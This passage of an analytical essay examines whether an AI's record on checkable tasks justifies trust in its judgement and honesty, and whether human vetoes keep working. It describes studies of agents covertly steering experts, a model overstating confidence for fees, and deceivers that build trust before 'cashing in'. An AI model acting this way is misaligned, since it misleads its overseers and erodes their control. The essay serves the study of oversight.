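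That choice is the best evidence in the match for the value of human judgement. Shin could not outplay KataGo in general, but he knew which kind of game put him at the least disadvantage. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* reports his comment that when he just copied AI moves, he got into heavy fighting and often lost easily. As in chess, an engine's best move may depend on a follow-up that the person can't find. In an interview with Kim Eun-young (2026), *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, Shin said that players should understand AI instead of imitating it. This fits the distinction between reasons and copied moves, although he became independent only after years of training with KataGo and a great deal of imitation, and he credits KataGo with helping him become number one.

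Shin told Kim Eun-young that he didn't think he had beaten AI, only that he had become convinced the gap could narrow. He also said that people can barely hold out in even games. Three games is also a small sample. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would still win at least two of the three about 22% of the time. This wasn't the first such win either. Lee had beaten HanDol with two handicap stones in 2019, then lost to it on the same terms.

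A player with a head start can also win while being wrong in nearly every disagreement. If Shin gave up half a point on each of 20 moves, he would lose 10 points of his head start and still win by 7. If he had been overseeing KataGo with the power to veto its moves, each veto on one of those 20 would have made its play weaker.

Researchers could use the recorded games to find out how good the best human player's objections were. They could list the positions in which he chose a different move from the one KataGo would choose in 20 seconds, then have KataGo analyze both moves for several hours. This would show how often the longer analysis favored his move, and might show in which kinds of position his objections should be taken seriously. It would miss any error that KataGo makes however long it runs, so somebody would have to check those positions by another method.

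## Whether a record on checkable questions justifies trust on judgement calls

When a player and KataGo disagree about a move, a longer search will usually show who was right. Many of the decisions people now bring to an AI can't be tested this way. Suppose the wind farm's owner asks the engineer's system whether to close the ageing site or fit new turbines, and the system recommends closing it. The engineer disagrees, but she remembers that the system was right about the cracked bearing when she was sure it was wrong, so perhaps she should believe it here too.

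She is using the system's record on checkable questions to justify trusting it on a judgement call, where the evidence allows more than one defensible answer and no later result will settle the matter. If that step is sound, a system that keeps being right in disagreements about bearings has also earned a say in what the wind farm is for. If it isn't, she could in practice lose her veto over decisions on which the system has no record.

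### Proofs that nobody had to trust

The most impressive record of this kind came from mathematics in 2026. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The usual method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n grids, so doubling n means eight times the work. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the minimum to be 2. Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof puts the minimum at exactly 9/4. Doubling n would then mean about 4.8 times the work, and no method could do better as n grows.

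The same day OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture concerns polyhedra, flat-sided shapes that can have any number of dimensions. On an ordinary cube, a walk along the edges from one corner to the opposite one takes three steps. The conjecture held that the walk stays fairly short however many sides and dimensions the shape has. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026) covers the result in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

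The disproof passed Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from what came before. OpenAI also formalised the matrix exponent in Lean. A mathematician who had been certain that the exponent was 2 therefore had to give up her belief, whether or not she trusted the AI. She could have accepted the same proof from a known liar. People still have to read the definitions to confirm that the formal statement means what the announcement claims, and they can get this wrong. But this is much easier than judging the proof, and it doesn't depend on the AI's reputation.

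So the veto was not weakened here, because Lean would have rejected a faulty proof whether or not anyone suspected a fault. It would also reject the next faulty proof, however deferential mathematicians had become.

### What the proofs leave out of the record

The checker also makes the system look more reliable than it is. Suppose a system writes 100 proofs and only ten are sound. Lean rejects the other 90, so the public sees ten surprising correct answers and no mistakes. If the same system then writes 100 policy memos, no program removes the bad ones. The share of the system's confident claims that were right, counting those the checker rejected, would be a better guide to the memos.

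The proofs are still strong evidence of mathematical ability, because it is hard to find even one answer that people had failed to find for decades. But they carry almost no information about the system's leanings, because those can't change whether a theorem is true. On a judgement call, prior beliefs can decide the answer.

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) measured the effect of leaving room for judgement. In one experiment, AI agents analysed the same medical evidence with the exposure labelled as either alcohol or a vaccine. When the prompt gave no strong hint about the right analysis, the model GLM-5.2's conclusions differed by 88 percentage points between the two labels. When the researchers made the intended analysis clearer, for example by specifying that they wanted the total causal effect, the gap fell to 72 points in one variant and 54 in the other.

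An agent can reasonably demand more evidence that a vaccine is harmful than that alcohol is, but a reader who asks what the data show may not realise how much of the answer came from the agent's expectations. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found a similar effect in political science, public health, psychology and biology. Agents were given opposite beliefs but were not told to aim for a particular result. They reported different and often opposing conclusions from the same data, partly because they tried several analyses and tended to report one that suited the belief.

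If the engineer's system has a leaning about old wind farms, she could study its bearing forecasts for years without discovering it.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

An agent's leaning matters less if experts notice it and make up their own minds. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026).

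In the study, 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention changed, each spent about an hour with Claude Code analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative offered its members a subsidised advisory service. Each practitioner had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend either rolling it out to every farm or discontinuing it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of roughly 3–4% to justify a roll-out.

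*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four choices in the analysis, each of which had two defensible options, along with the final recommendation.

| Decision | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjusting the levels for differences between farms | Difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time |
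| Farms covered | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | Discontinue | Roll out |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting any data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

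On the four analytical choices, the analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would have been about 50%.

In most of these cases, the analyst probably did not drop an objection. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) ("Experts follow the agent without noticing") reports that the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one in 77% of decisions, and the researchers think many analysts had no opinion by then. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched. They were 53 percentage points less likely to switch when the agent agreed with them.

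The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its lean there moved people by 17 points, which could be chance in a group this small. But the earlier choices had already shaped the estimate that the analyst would compare with the board's threshold. In an analysis that Herdagdelen and colleagues call exploratory, the randomly assigned leans predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A manager with a veto over the final recommendation would see a competent estimate on one side of the threshold, with little sign that randomly assigned leans had helped to put it there.

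She couldn't have learned this from the analysts' own accounts either. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick points out that a review that looks only for mistakes won't find this kind of influence, because the decisions aren't mistaken.

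That also makes it hard to say what the analysts did wrong. On any single choice, they did not make the answer less accurate by following the agent to one defensible option. IT Home (IT之家), a Chinese technology news site, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An employer who saw those figures would want analysts to use the agent.

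The employer loses independent opinions. The agent's leans cancel out across many analysts when coin flips assign its side, but they probably wouldn't in ordinary use. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Twenty analysts who used it to study the same service might therefore agree, and a reader could count their agreement as twenty independent opinions when it was closer to one.

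The trial has limits. The agent had instructions to take a side, which may make it more persuasive than an agent with a mild preference. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. The researchers registered their plan after the first 17 participants had started. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, adds that the task had fairly low stakes and was close to value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to persuade on things they care about.

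Most importantly for the engineer, every analyst worked with the same agent, and nobody varied its past record. The trial shows that experts follow an AI on judgement calls, but it can't show that they do so because the AI has been right before. Analysts who said they trusted AI less were not reliably harder to influence, which counts a little against that explanation. But all the analysts had just watched the agent write code that worked. That small record on checkable questions, built up in the same hour, may have made them more inclined to accept the agent's views on what to measure.

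### Does the ability carry over?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so excellence on checkable questions should count for something elsewhere. A simple model shows how much. Suppose an adviser is x standard deviations better than the average expert on checkable questions, and the correlation between that ability and good judgement is r. If both abilities follow a bell curve, the best guess is that the adviser's judgement is r × x standard deviations above the average. For an adviser three standard deviations ahead:

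| Correlation | Best guess for its judgement | Chance it beats the average expert | Chance it is as good as the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 above average | 73% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 above average | 96% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 2.4 above average | over 99% | 90% |

Even a weak correlation between skill on checkable questions and good judgement justifies some trust, but only a strong one justifies treating a brilliant prover as a brilliant strategist. A correlation found among people may not hold for AI systems, because developers can train a model on enormous numbers of problems that a program grades, and its skill on them can rise a long way without much change in its judgement. Testing models on judgement directly gives better evidence.

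Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for research direction in *TASTE*. They had a language model write AI safety research proposals and experienced researchers score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only 92 pairs of proposals on which confidence and agreement were high. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Someone flipping a coin would do at least as well as Fable 5 about 4% of the time. Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026) and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

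Those scores near 50% look more like poor judgement than superior judgement, at least by the standards people currently have. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points for disagreeing with them. But the benchmark kept the comparisons researchers felt surest about, and such a model ought to share most of those preferences, even if it departed from them on harder cases.

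Models do better in other tests. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. It measured how much computing each model needed to match the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that expert baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

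The two results differ because the tasks do. In TasteVal, someone had already chosen the problem and a scoring method, and a model could learn from each experiment before designing the next. The researchers who compared proposals had to decide what was worth finding out. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found the same split in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that AI can take over "number-go-up tasks", whose output anyone can measure, but that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

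Models that look alike on benchmarks can also differ at ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index.

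Epoch also found that models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks and preferred their own output to better human work. Because of this bias, a model asked to compare its plan for the wind farm with the engineer's might choose its own, and she could not check that choice by sending a crew up the tower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes Astra as very intelligent but very unwise, able to solve extremely hard problems while finding it extremely hard to work out what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but it is consistent with Epoch's scores.

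This evidence covers only models available in 2026, and a weakness found in November may be fixed by spring. But it does show that a model can be superb at checkable problems and mediocre at choosing among uncheckable ones, so a new record in mathematics is weak evidence that the model's judgement has caught up.

### Why people trust human experts further

A defender of the inference can reply that this standard would rule out most human expertise. A patient who knows a surgeon's complication rate still asks the surgeon whether to have the operation at all, and most people find that reasonable. If a surgeon's good record justifies some trust in their judgement, refusing to extend the same trust to a machine looks like prejudice.

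The reply is partly right. A system that has predicted failures well for years probably knows things that bear on closing the wind farm, such as how fast repair costs will climb, and the engineer should give its forecast of those costs a lot of weight. But the surgeon's advice rests on more than the complication rate. Surgeons have watched patients live with the decision and heard colleagues criticise their choices, and most know what it is like to fear an operation. An AI adviser could have counterparts to these experiences, but a list of theorems is not evidence that it does.

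People also differ in which advisers they want when values are involved. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people three chatbots' replies to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. One chatbot recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured but didn't share those values, another shared the values but recommended the opposite decision, and the third shared the values and recommended the favoured decision. Participants most often chose to consult the second (40% of the time), so many were evidently willing to hear a contrary conclusion from an adviser who shared their values. But on later hypothetical tasks, 12% wanted none of the three for a consultation, and 38% wanted none when the chatbot would act for them.

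No record on bearings or theorems would tell these participants what they wanted to know, which was what the adviser cared about. (An adviser could also state values it does not act on, which is a separate problem.)

People who are accurate in one field aren't always accurate in another either. Superforecasters are people who have predicted events unusually accurately, mostly in politics and economics. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, while AI experts did better. The AI experts had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the figure was $100 billion by July.

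### Forecasts as slow feedback

That comparison was possible because the outcomes of the forecasts became known. Many decisions that look like judgement calls include questions that can be checked in the same way. Whether to close the wind farm depends partly on what electricity will sell for in five years and how many gearboxes will fail before then. An adviser that gives probabilities for such events builds a record much more relevant to the decision than its record on bearings, even if the choice among the outcomes remains a matter of values.

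The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported from its ForecastBench test that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model 0.101. It projected from the trend that models would draw level around the end of 2026, with a wide margin of error. Models have improved a great deal since those scores, so they are a poor guide to who is ahead now. At that level, though, the best people could no longer assume that their objection to an AI's forecast was the better bet.

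A long enough record would take years to collect. By the earlier arithmetic, an adviser that has won 30 disagreements in a row could still be wrong in a tenth of such disagreements. A ministry that disagrees with its adviser over four forecasts a year, each of which takes a year to resolve, would need more than eight years to collect 30 results, and the model would have changed many times by then. Like the doctor who turned down the biopsies, the ministry would also learn little about the policies it rejected. Pooling forecasts from many ministries would shorten the wait if their questions were alike.

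### Tests that would settle it

Researchers can sometimes test judgement without waiting for outcomes by limiting an adviser to what was known at an earlier date. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the scientific literature as it stood in 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals in four fields, and compared these with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models matched the human communities in broad direction but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, this test measures judgement against what people chose to work on, so a model that proposed an excellent idea that everyone neglected would score badly.

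A better test would check whether the chosen work succeeded. An AI and a panel of experts could each pick the more promising of two proposals, teams could carry out both, and reviewers who didn't know the predictions could judge the results. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an adviser that is right 60% of the time from a coin flip, researchers would need about 195 pairs, or nearly 400 projects. That would be very expensive with human teams, but AI agents could now run many small projects cheaply. Repeating the test with many models would show how closely success on these pairs correlates with success in mathematics, and so which row of the correlation table is closest to the truth.

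A second experiment would test how the record affects the analysts. Researchers could repeat the farming trial with the same coin flips, but first show some analysts the agent solving checkable problems whose answers looked wrong, and show others the same agent failing at them. If analysts who had seen the successes followed the agent's lean much more often, they would be extending their trust to questions where that record is weak evidence. If both groups followed it about 86% of the time, a fluent case for one option would be enough to move them without a record of success.

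## Whether a good record can show that an adviser is honest

Even if skill with bearings carried over perfectly to decisions about the whole wind farm, the engineer would still need to know whether the system was using that skill for her benefit. An adviser can be competent enough to know the right answer without being honest enough to tell her. The system's correct answer about the bearing in March was evidence of its competence, but whether it was also evidence of honesty depends on what a dishonest system would have recommended that day.

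An AI system can be dishonest in this sense without malice, by making recommendations that serve some other aim, such as its owner's repair budget, when its own calculations support different ones.

### What a thousand correct answers prove

Suppose the engineer starts out 90% sure that the system is honest, and it then answers n questions correctly. To keep things simple, suppose an honest system would get them all right and a dishonest one would slip on each with probability s. Her confidence in its honesty should now be

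0.9 ÷ [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − s)ⁿ].

If a person is 90% confident that a system is honest, and a dishonest system would also answer every question correctly, 1,000 correct answers leave her confidence at 90%. If a dishonest system would get 1% of questions wrong, it would have only about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions correctly in a row, so 300 correct answers raise her confidence to about 99.5%.

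| How often a dishonest system would slip | Confidence after 300 correct answers | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.3% | 90.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92.4% | 96.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.5% | over 99.99% |

A more competent deceiver slips less often, so the better the system, the weaker its record is as evidence of honesty.

The engineer is also unlikely to know s. Suppose she divides her 10% suspicion equally between careless deceivers, which would slip in 1% of cases, and patient ones, which would answer every routine question correctly. After 300 correct answers, she has almost ruled out careless deceivers and should be 94.5% sure that the system is honest. More correct answers can't raise that figure above 94.7%, because a patient deceiver would also give them.

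She learns more from answers that a dishonest system would have been reluctant to give. In March the system ordered a repair. Suppose she suspects it of secretly trying to cut this year's repair bill, and thinks such a system would have given that order only a fifth as often as an honest one. The order then raises her confidence that the system is honest from 90% to about 98%. It would take about 160 routine answers to do the same if a dishonest system slipped up in 1% of cases. But if she suspects the system of drumming up work for repair contractors, she would expect a dishonest system to give that order too. To judge the system's honesty from its answers, she needs some idea of what else it might be trying to achieve.

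### An adviser who waits

In *A Theory of Credibility*, the economist Joel Sobel (1985) studied when a dishonest adviser would tell the truth. In the model, a person repeatedly takes advice from either a friend, who has the same aims and always tells the truth, or an enemy, who has opposite aims. Some decisions matter more than others, and after each one the person learns whether the advice was true.

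The enemy gains from every lie that the person believes, but loses its influence once a lie is exposed. It therefore does best by telling the truth about small matters and then, in Sobel's phrase, "cashing in" on that reputation in a large one. Suppose an adviser wants the wind farm to lose money. A wrecked gearbox costs 60 times as much as an inspection, so the adviser could spare the engineer almost 60 needless inspections, then get her to believe one lie about a failing gearbox, and still leave the farm with a net loss.

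If she expected every enemy to wait for a gearbox question before lying, she would ignore advice about gearboxes, and enemies would gain nothing by waiting. So in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, some enemies lie earlier and expose themselves. In Sobel's model, a clean record therefore still justifies some extra trust. But if she sets the cost threshold for a veto from the adviser's average record, it will be too high for the decisions that matter most.

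*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) tested a version of this with 417 participants, mostly Paris undergraduates. In the standard setup, each receiver got 20 messages from one sender and learned after each whether it was true. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth, and the rest were people who earned more by misleading the receiver. The fifth message counted five times as much as any other.

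In equilibrium, about 14% of the human senders would have told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth round. The actual share was 28%, which made them slightly more common than the truthful computers. But of the receivers who had seen four true messages, 57% trusted their sender more and more through the fifth message. Another 24% became cautious at the fifth message and earned about 13% more over the first five rounds.

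In another version, receivers knew what the human senders stood to gain. Senders still did better by waiting to lie in the first two games, but from the third game on this advantage was no longer clear. Knowing an adviser's aims seems to help people who have had some practice, but mistakes with gearboxes would be too serious for the engineer to practise on them.

The enemy in Sobel's model always knows the truth, so any wrong answer it gives is a lie and exposes it. Benabou and Laroque (1992, *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*) extended the model to advisers with imperfect information and found that an opportunist could mislead people repeatedly without their ever being certain of it. AI advisers also make honest mistakes. Suppose an honest system is wrong in 5% of cases and a dishonest one adds lies in another 1%. If the engineer's system has been wrong in exactly 5% of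 cases, she would need about 3,200 checked answers, instead of 300, to become 99.5% sure of its honesty.

### An honest adviser with a reason to mislead

Sobel assumed that the friend tells the truth. Stephen Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asked whether a friend would. In Morris's model, a person asks an adviser a yes-or-no question, and the adviser has evidence that is usually right but never certain. A good adviser wants exactly what the person wants, while a bad one wants to push the person towards yes whatever the evidence. The person makes a decision, learns the true answer, revises their opinion of the adviser and then asks about something new.

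Bad advisers say yes more often than good ones, so saying yes damages an adviser's reputation even when the answer is correct. Suppose the person is 90% sure that the adviser is good, the evidence is right 75% of the time, yes and no are equally likely to be true, and bad advisers always say yes. A yes that proves correct lowers the person's confidence to 87%, and a yes that proves wrong lowers it to 69%. A no raises it to 100%, even if it proves wrong, because a bad adviser never says no.

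If the engineer suspected the system of favouring repair contractors, its success in March should have raised her opinion of its competence and slightly lowered her confidence in its honesty.

A good adviser who wants to be believed later has a reason to say no when the evidence points to yes. Morris proves that if later decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the first answer conveys no information. In the model, suspicion can also restrain bad advisers and help the person identify them. Whether these benefits outweigh the lost information depends on the model's parameters.

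An earlier draft, Morris (1997), considers a bad adviser who is truthful but incompetent. Incompetent scientists report surprising findings more often than competent ones, so a competent scientist who sees something very surprising may keep quiet and build a reputation on conservative findings first. An AI adviser that behaved this way would hold back its counterintuitive answers, which people could learn the most from.

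The problem doesn't arise in Sobel's model, because the enemy there lies in both directions, so neither answer looks suspicious in itself. It also doesn't arise if advisers can later prove what evidence they had. An AI that submits its proofs to Lean has no reason to hide a surprising theorem, but one that advises on whether to close a wind farm might hold back a surprising recommendation.

Both models treat advice as cheap talk, so a false answer is no harder to give than a true one. This assumption suits AI advisers fairly well. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) points out that language models usually answer after seeing the relevant information and cannot commit to an honest policy that outsiders could verify.

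Other assumptions fit AI systems less well. Sobel's enemy keeps the same aims throughout, whereas an AI system's aims may change whenever its developer updates it. In Morris's model, the adviser cares about its reputation, but with an AI system, the developer may be the one who cares. A company could train an honest system to avoid recommendations that sound self-serving, and users would lose the same information as in Morris's model, even if the system did not care about its reputation.

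A biased adviser can also avoid lying by being vague. *Truthful AI Advisors* uses an older model by Crawford and Sobel in which the true value lies somewhere between 0 and 1. If the adviser wants the person to act as though the value were 0.12 higher than it is, it can credibly tell them only whether the value is above or below 0.26. Nobody would catch this adviser in a wrong answer, so its record would look perfect.

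### Deception chess

Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, describes the first game in which members of the web forum LessWrong tested dishonest chess advice. A weak player faced a stronger computer opponent and could consult three advisers who were better than both. One adviser was honest, and the other two wanted the player to lose. The player was supposed to know this, but not which adviser was honest. The player and advisers discussed the moves online, with three hours for the whole game.

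The first player, Alex, had a rating of roughly 800 to 900 and beat a computer that Zane estimated at 1,200 to 1,300. Yet Alex finished the game 70% sure that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. Much like Sobel's enemy, that adviser had planned to give mostly honest advice and betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before the betrayal. The same adviser also made up a warning about a trapped queen to talk Alex out of a move. A chess engine later showed that the danger was real, so the attempted deception may have saved Alex from a losing mistake.

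Zane, the honest adviser, had a problem like the one Morris describes. Late in the game, Zane recommended a pawn move that looked like a sacrifice, and the others were too suspicious to accept it. Zane wondered afterwards whether it would have been better to avoid suggesting suspicious-looking moves, even ones that seemed right.

Max, a beginner, lost the second game. With time running out, he captured a rook on a dishonest adviser's advice, while the honest adviser insisted that it was a terrible blunder. Max said afterwards that he was sure the adviser he had followed was lying. He hadn't realised that there were two liars, but once he knew, he correctly named the other.

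So Alex won despite misjudging the advisers, while Max judged them well and lost. Alex had focused on whether each move looked good and avoided risky positions, which was easier than working out whom to trust. That approach requires enough skill to recognise a good move when somebody else suggests it. Max may have lacked that skill, and people may lack it too when an AI is far better than they are.

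Two games are far too few to show how well people cope with dishonest advisers. One win in two is compatible with a true winning rate of anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The players, advisers and opponents also differed between the games, Max was confused by chess notation, and no games had only honest advisers for comparison. Zane would have needed about 93 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the winning rate from 70% to 50%. One reader suggested having language models play all the parts. This would make it practical to run many games, but it would not test human judgement.

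### Whether training could produce such an adviser

Mitchell and colleagues warned that training on users' approval can reward answers that merely read well. The risk is greatest where people can't check the answer, so this training could produce a system that has an excellent record on checkable questions but habitually pleases people on judgement calls. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, cite 2025 research by Williams and colleagues as evidence that training on human feedback can make models manipulative and deceptive, and add that this can happen without anyone intending it.

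Lasting hidden aims are a more serious possibility. Suppose one model aims to help people, while another has a different aim but has learned that helpful answers earn rewards. If both give the same answers in training, they get the same scores, so training cannot favour the first. The engineer had the same difficulty when 1,000 correct answers left her at 90%.

Arghal and colleagues studied the more ordinary temptation to overstate confidence. In their model, a user decides whether to give a task to an AI agent, which earns a fee whenever she does. The agent knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. The user doesn't know how able or honest the agent is, and she sees the result only if she gives it the task. Arghal and colleagues proved that consistently honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, the agent could claim high confidence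 in a task it expected to fail, and she would take the failure for an honest mistake. Real users may do the same, since participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments could not tell an assistant's errors from deliberate attempts to mislead them.

The researchers then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that this behaviour eliminated 68% of the gains from delegation. Most of the loss arose because the reports lacked information that even a user who understood the agent's incentives could not recover.

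This shows that a model may mislead people when its role rewards it for doing so. It is much weaker evidence that models have stable hidden aims of their own, because the researchers supplied the incentive. The model also played poorly. It bluffed less than the theory predicted where full bluffing was the best policy, and it seemed to underestimate how secure its reputation was. Sobel's enemy, by contrast, has to keep one aim over a long relationship and judge its own credibility well. Flattery and overconfidence can show up in ordinary tests, so a model with those faults is more like the careless deceiver than the patient one.

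An adviser that was waiting for the right moment to deceive would leave little evidence of it beforehand, so the lack of such evidence is only mildly reassuring. It is reasonable to think that such an adviser is unlikely at present, but another thousand correct answers would give us no further reason to think so.

### Evidence from outside the record

The engineer could find out who profits from the system's recommendations and what its developers rewarded in training. She would then know which dishonest aims to consider, and so which of the system's answers are informative about its honesty. High-stakes tests could also help, unless the system can tell a test from a real decision.

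Researchers can also record a model's internal calculations while it answers and look for patterns that distinguish sincere answers from deceptive ones. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, a paper on cooperation between AI systems, suggests that computer systems could be much better at making their internal workings clear to others.

Even an imperfect inspection of this kind could do more than a long record. Suppose it flags 80% of dishonest systems and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If the engineer starts out 90% sure of the system's honesty, a pass raises her confidence to about 98% and a flag lowers it to 36%. Repeating the same inspection would add little, since a dishonest system that passed once would probably pass again.

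It is hard to measure how many dishonest systems the inspection really catches. Researchers need models they know to be dishonest, so they have to deliberately train some to deceive. A hidden aim that arose by accident might look different inside the model. If the inspection caught only 20% of systems with such aims, a pass would raise the engineer's confidence from 90% to just 91%.

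## Whether procedures can keep a veto working

A long record of correct answers cannot rule out that an AI is dishonest, and even an honest one makes mistakes. The wind farm's owner therefore has reason to want the engineer's veto to work, even if the engineer rarely needs it. Researchers disagree about whether any procedure can keep the veto working once the AI is usually right and the engineer is used to approving its recommendations.

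Gaube and colleagues think good design can make oversight effective. They want organisations to assign it to particular people, train them, and judge it by how much it reduces harm. They also divide the work into layers, so that one person might correct individual outputs as they appear, another might monitor results over weeks and have the system retrained, and a third might enforce legal rules. But they warn that poor design can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

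Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this illusion is the usual result. Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable, which lets vendors and agencies avoid blame for the harm. Green would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. By that standard, the wind farm's owner couldn't rely on engineers to catch the system's mistakes without first showing that they can.

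So Green's argument allows for a procedure supported by evidence, but policymakers adopt many rules before they have that evidence. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy.

### What Article 14 requires

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and stop it safely. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation, which amounts to a formal veto.

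The article names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. But it sets no minimum share of bad recommendations that an overseer must catch. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Even if a provider explains automation bias well, an engineer may still rely too much on the system if her employer gives her only two minutes per order.

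None of this applies yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original start date for the high-risk rules as 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Most systems in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The engineer's system may not be covered at all, because the amended law does not count performance optimisation or efficiency alone as a safety function.

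An experiment on warnings gives some reason to doubt that awareness is enough. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people classify shapes or photographs, first alone and later with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered. The researchers told everyone that the AI could make errors, and also urged one group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

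That group did no better overall. The instruction protected them at most slightly from wrong advice, and they gained a little less from right advice. They became somewhat more reluctant to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. The experiment compared a strong warning with a mild one, so it can't show how people do with no warning.

### Recording an answer first

Under a more demanding procedure, the engineer records her own answer before she sees the system's. She then has a definite view to compare with the recommendation, and if she stops forming views, she has to leave the forms blank. Her employer also gets a record of how often she is right on her own.

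Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with two other designs meant to make people think before accepting advice. One made them wait for the advice, and the other showed it only on request. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. An employer who chose software based on staff preferences would probably reject the version that best protected the veto.

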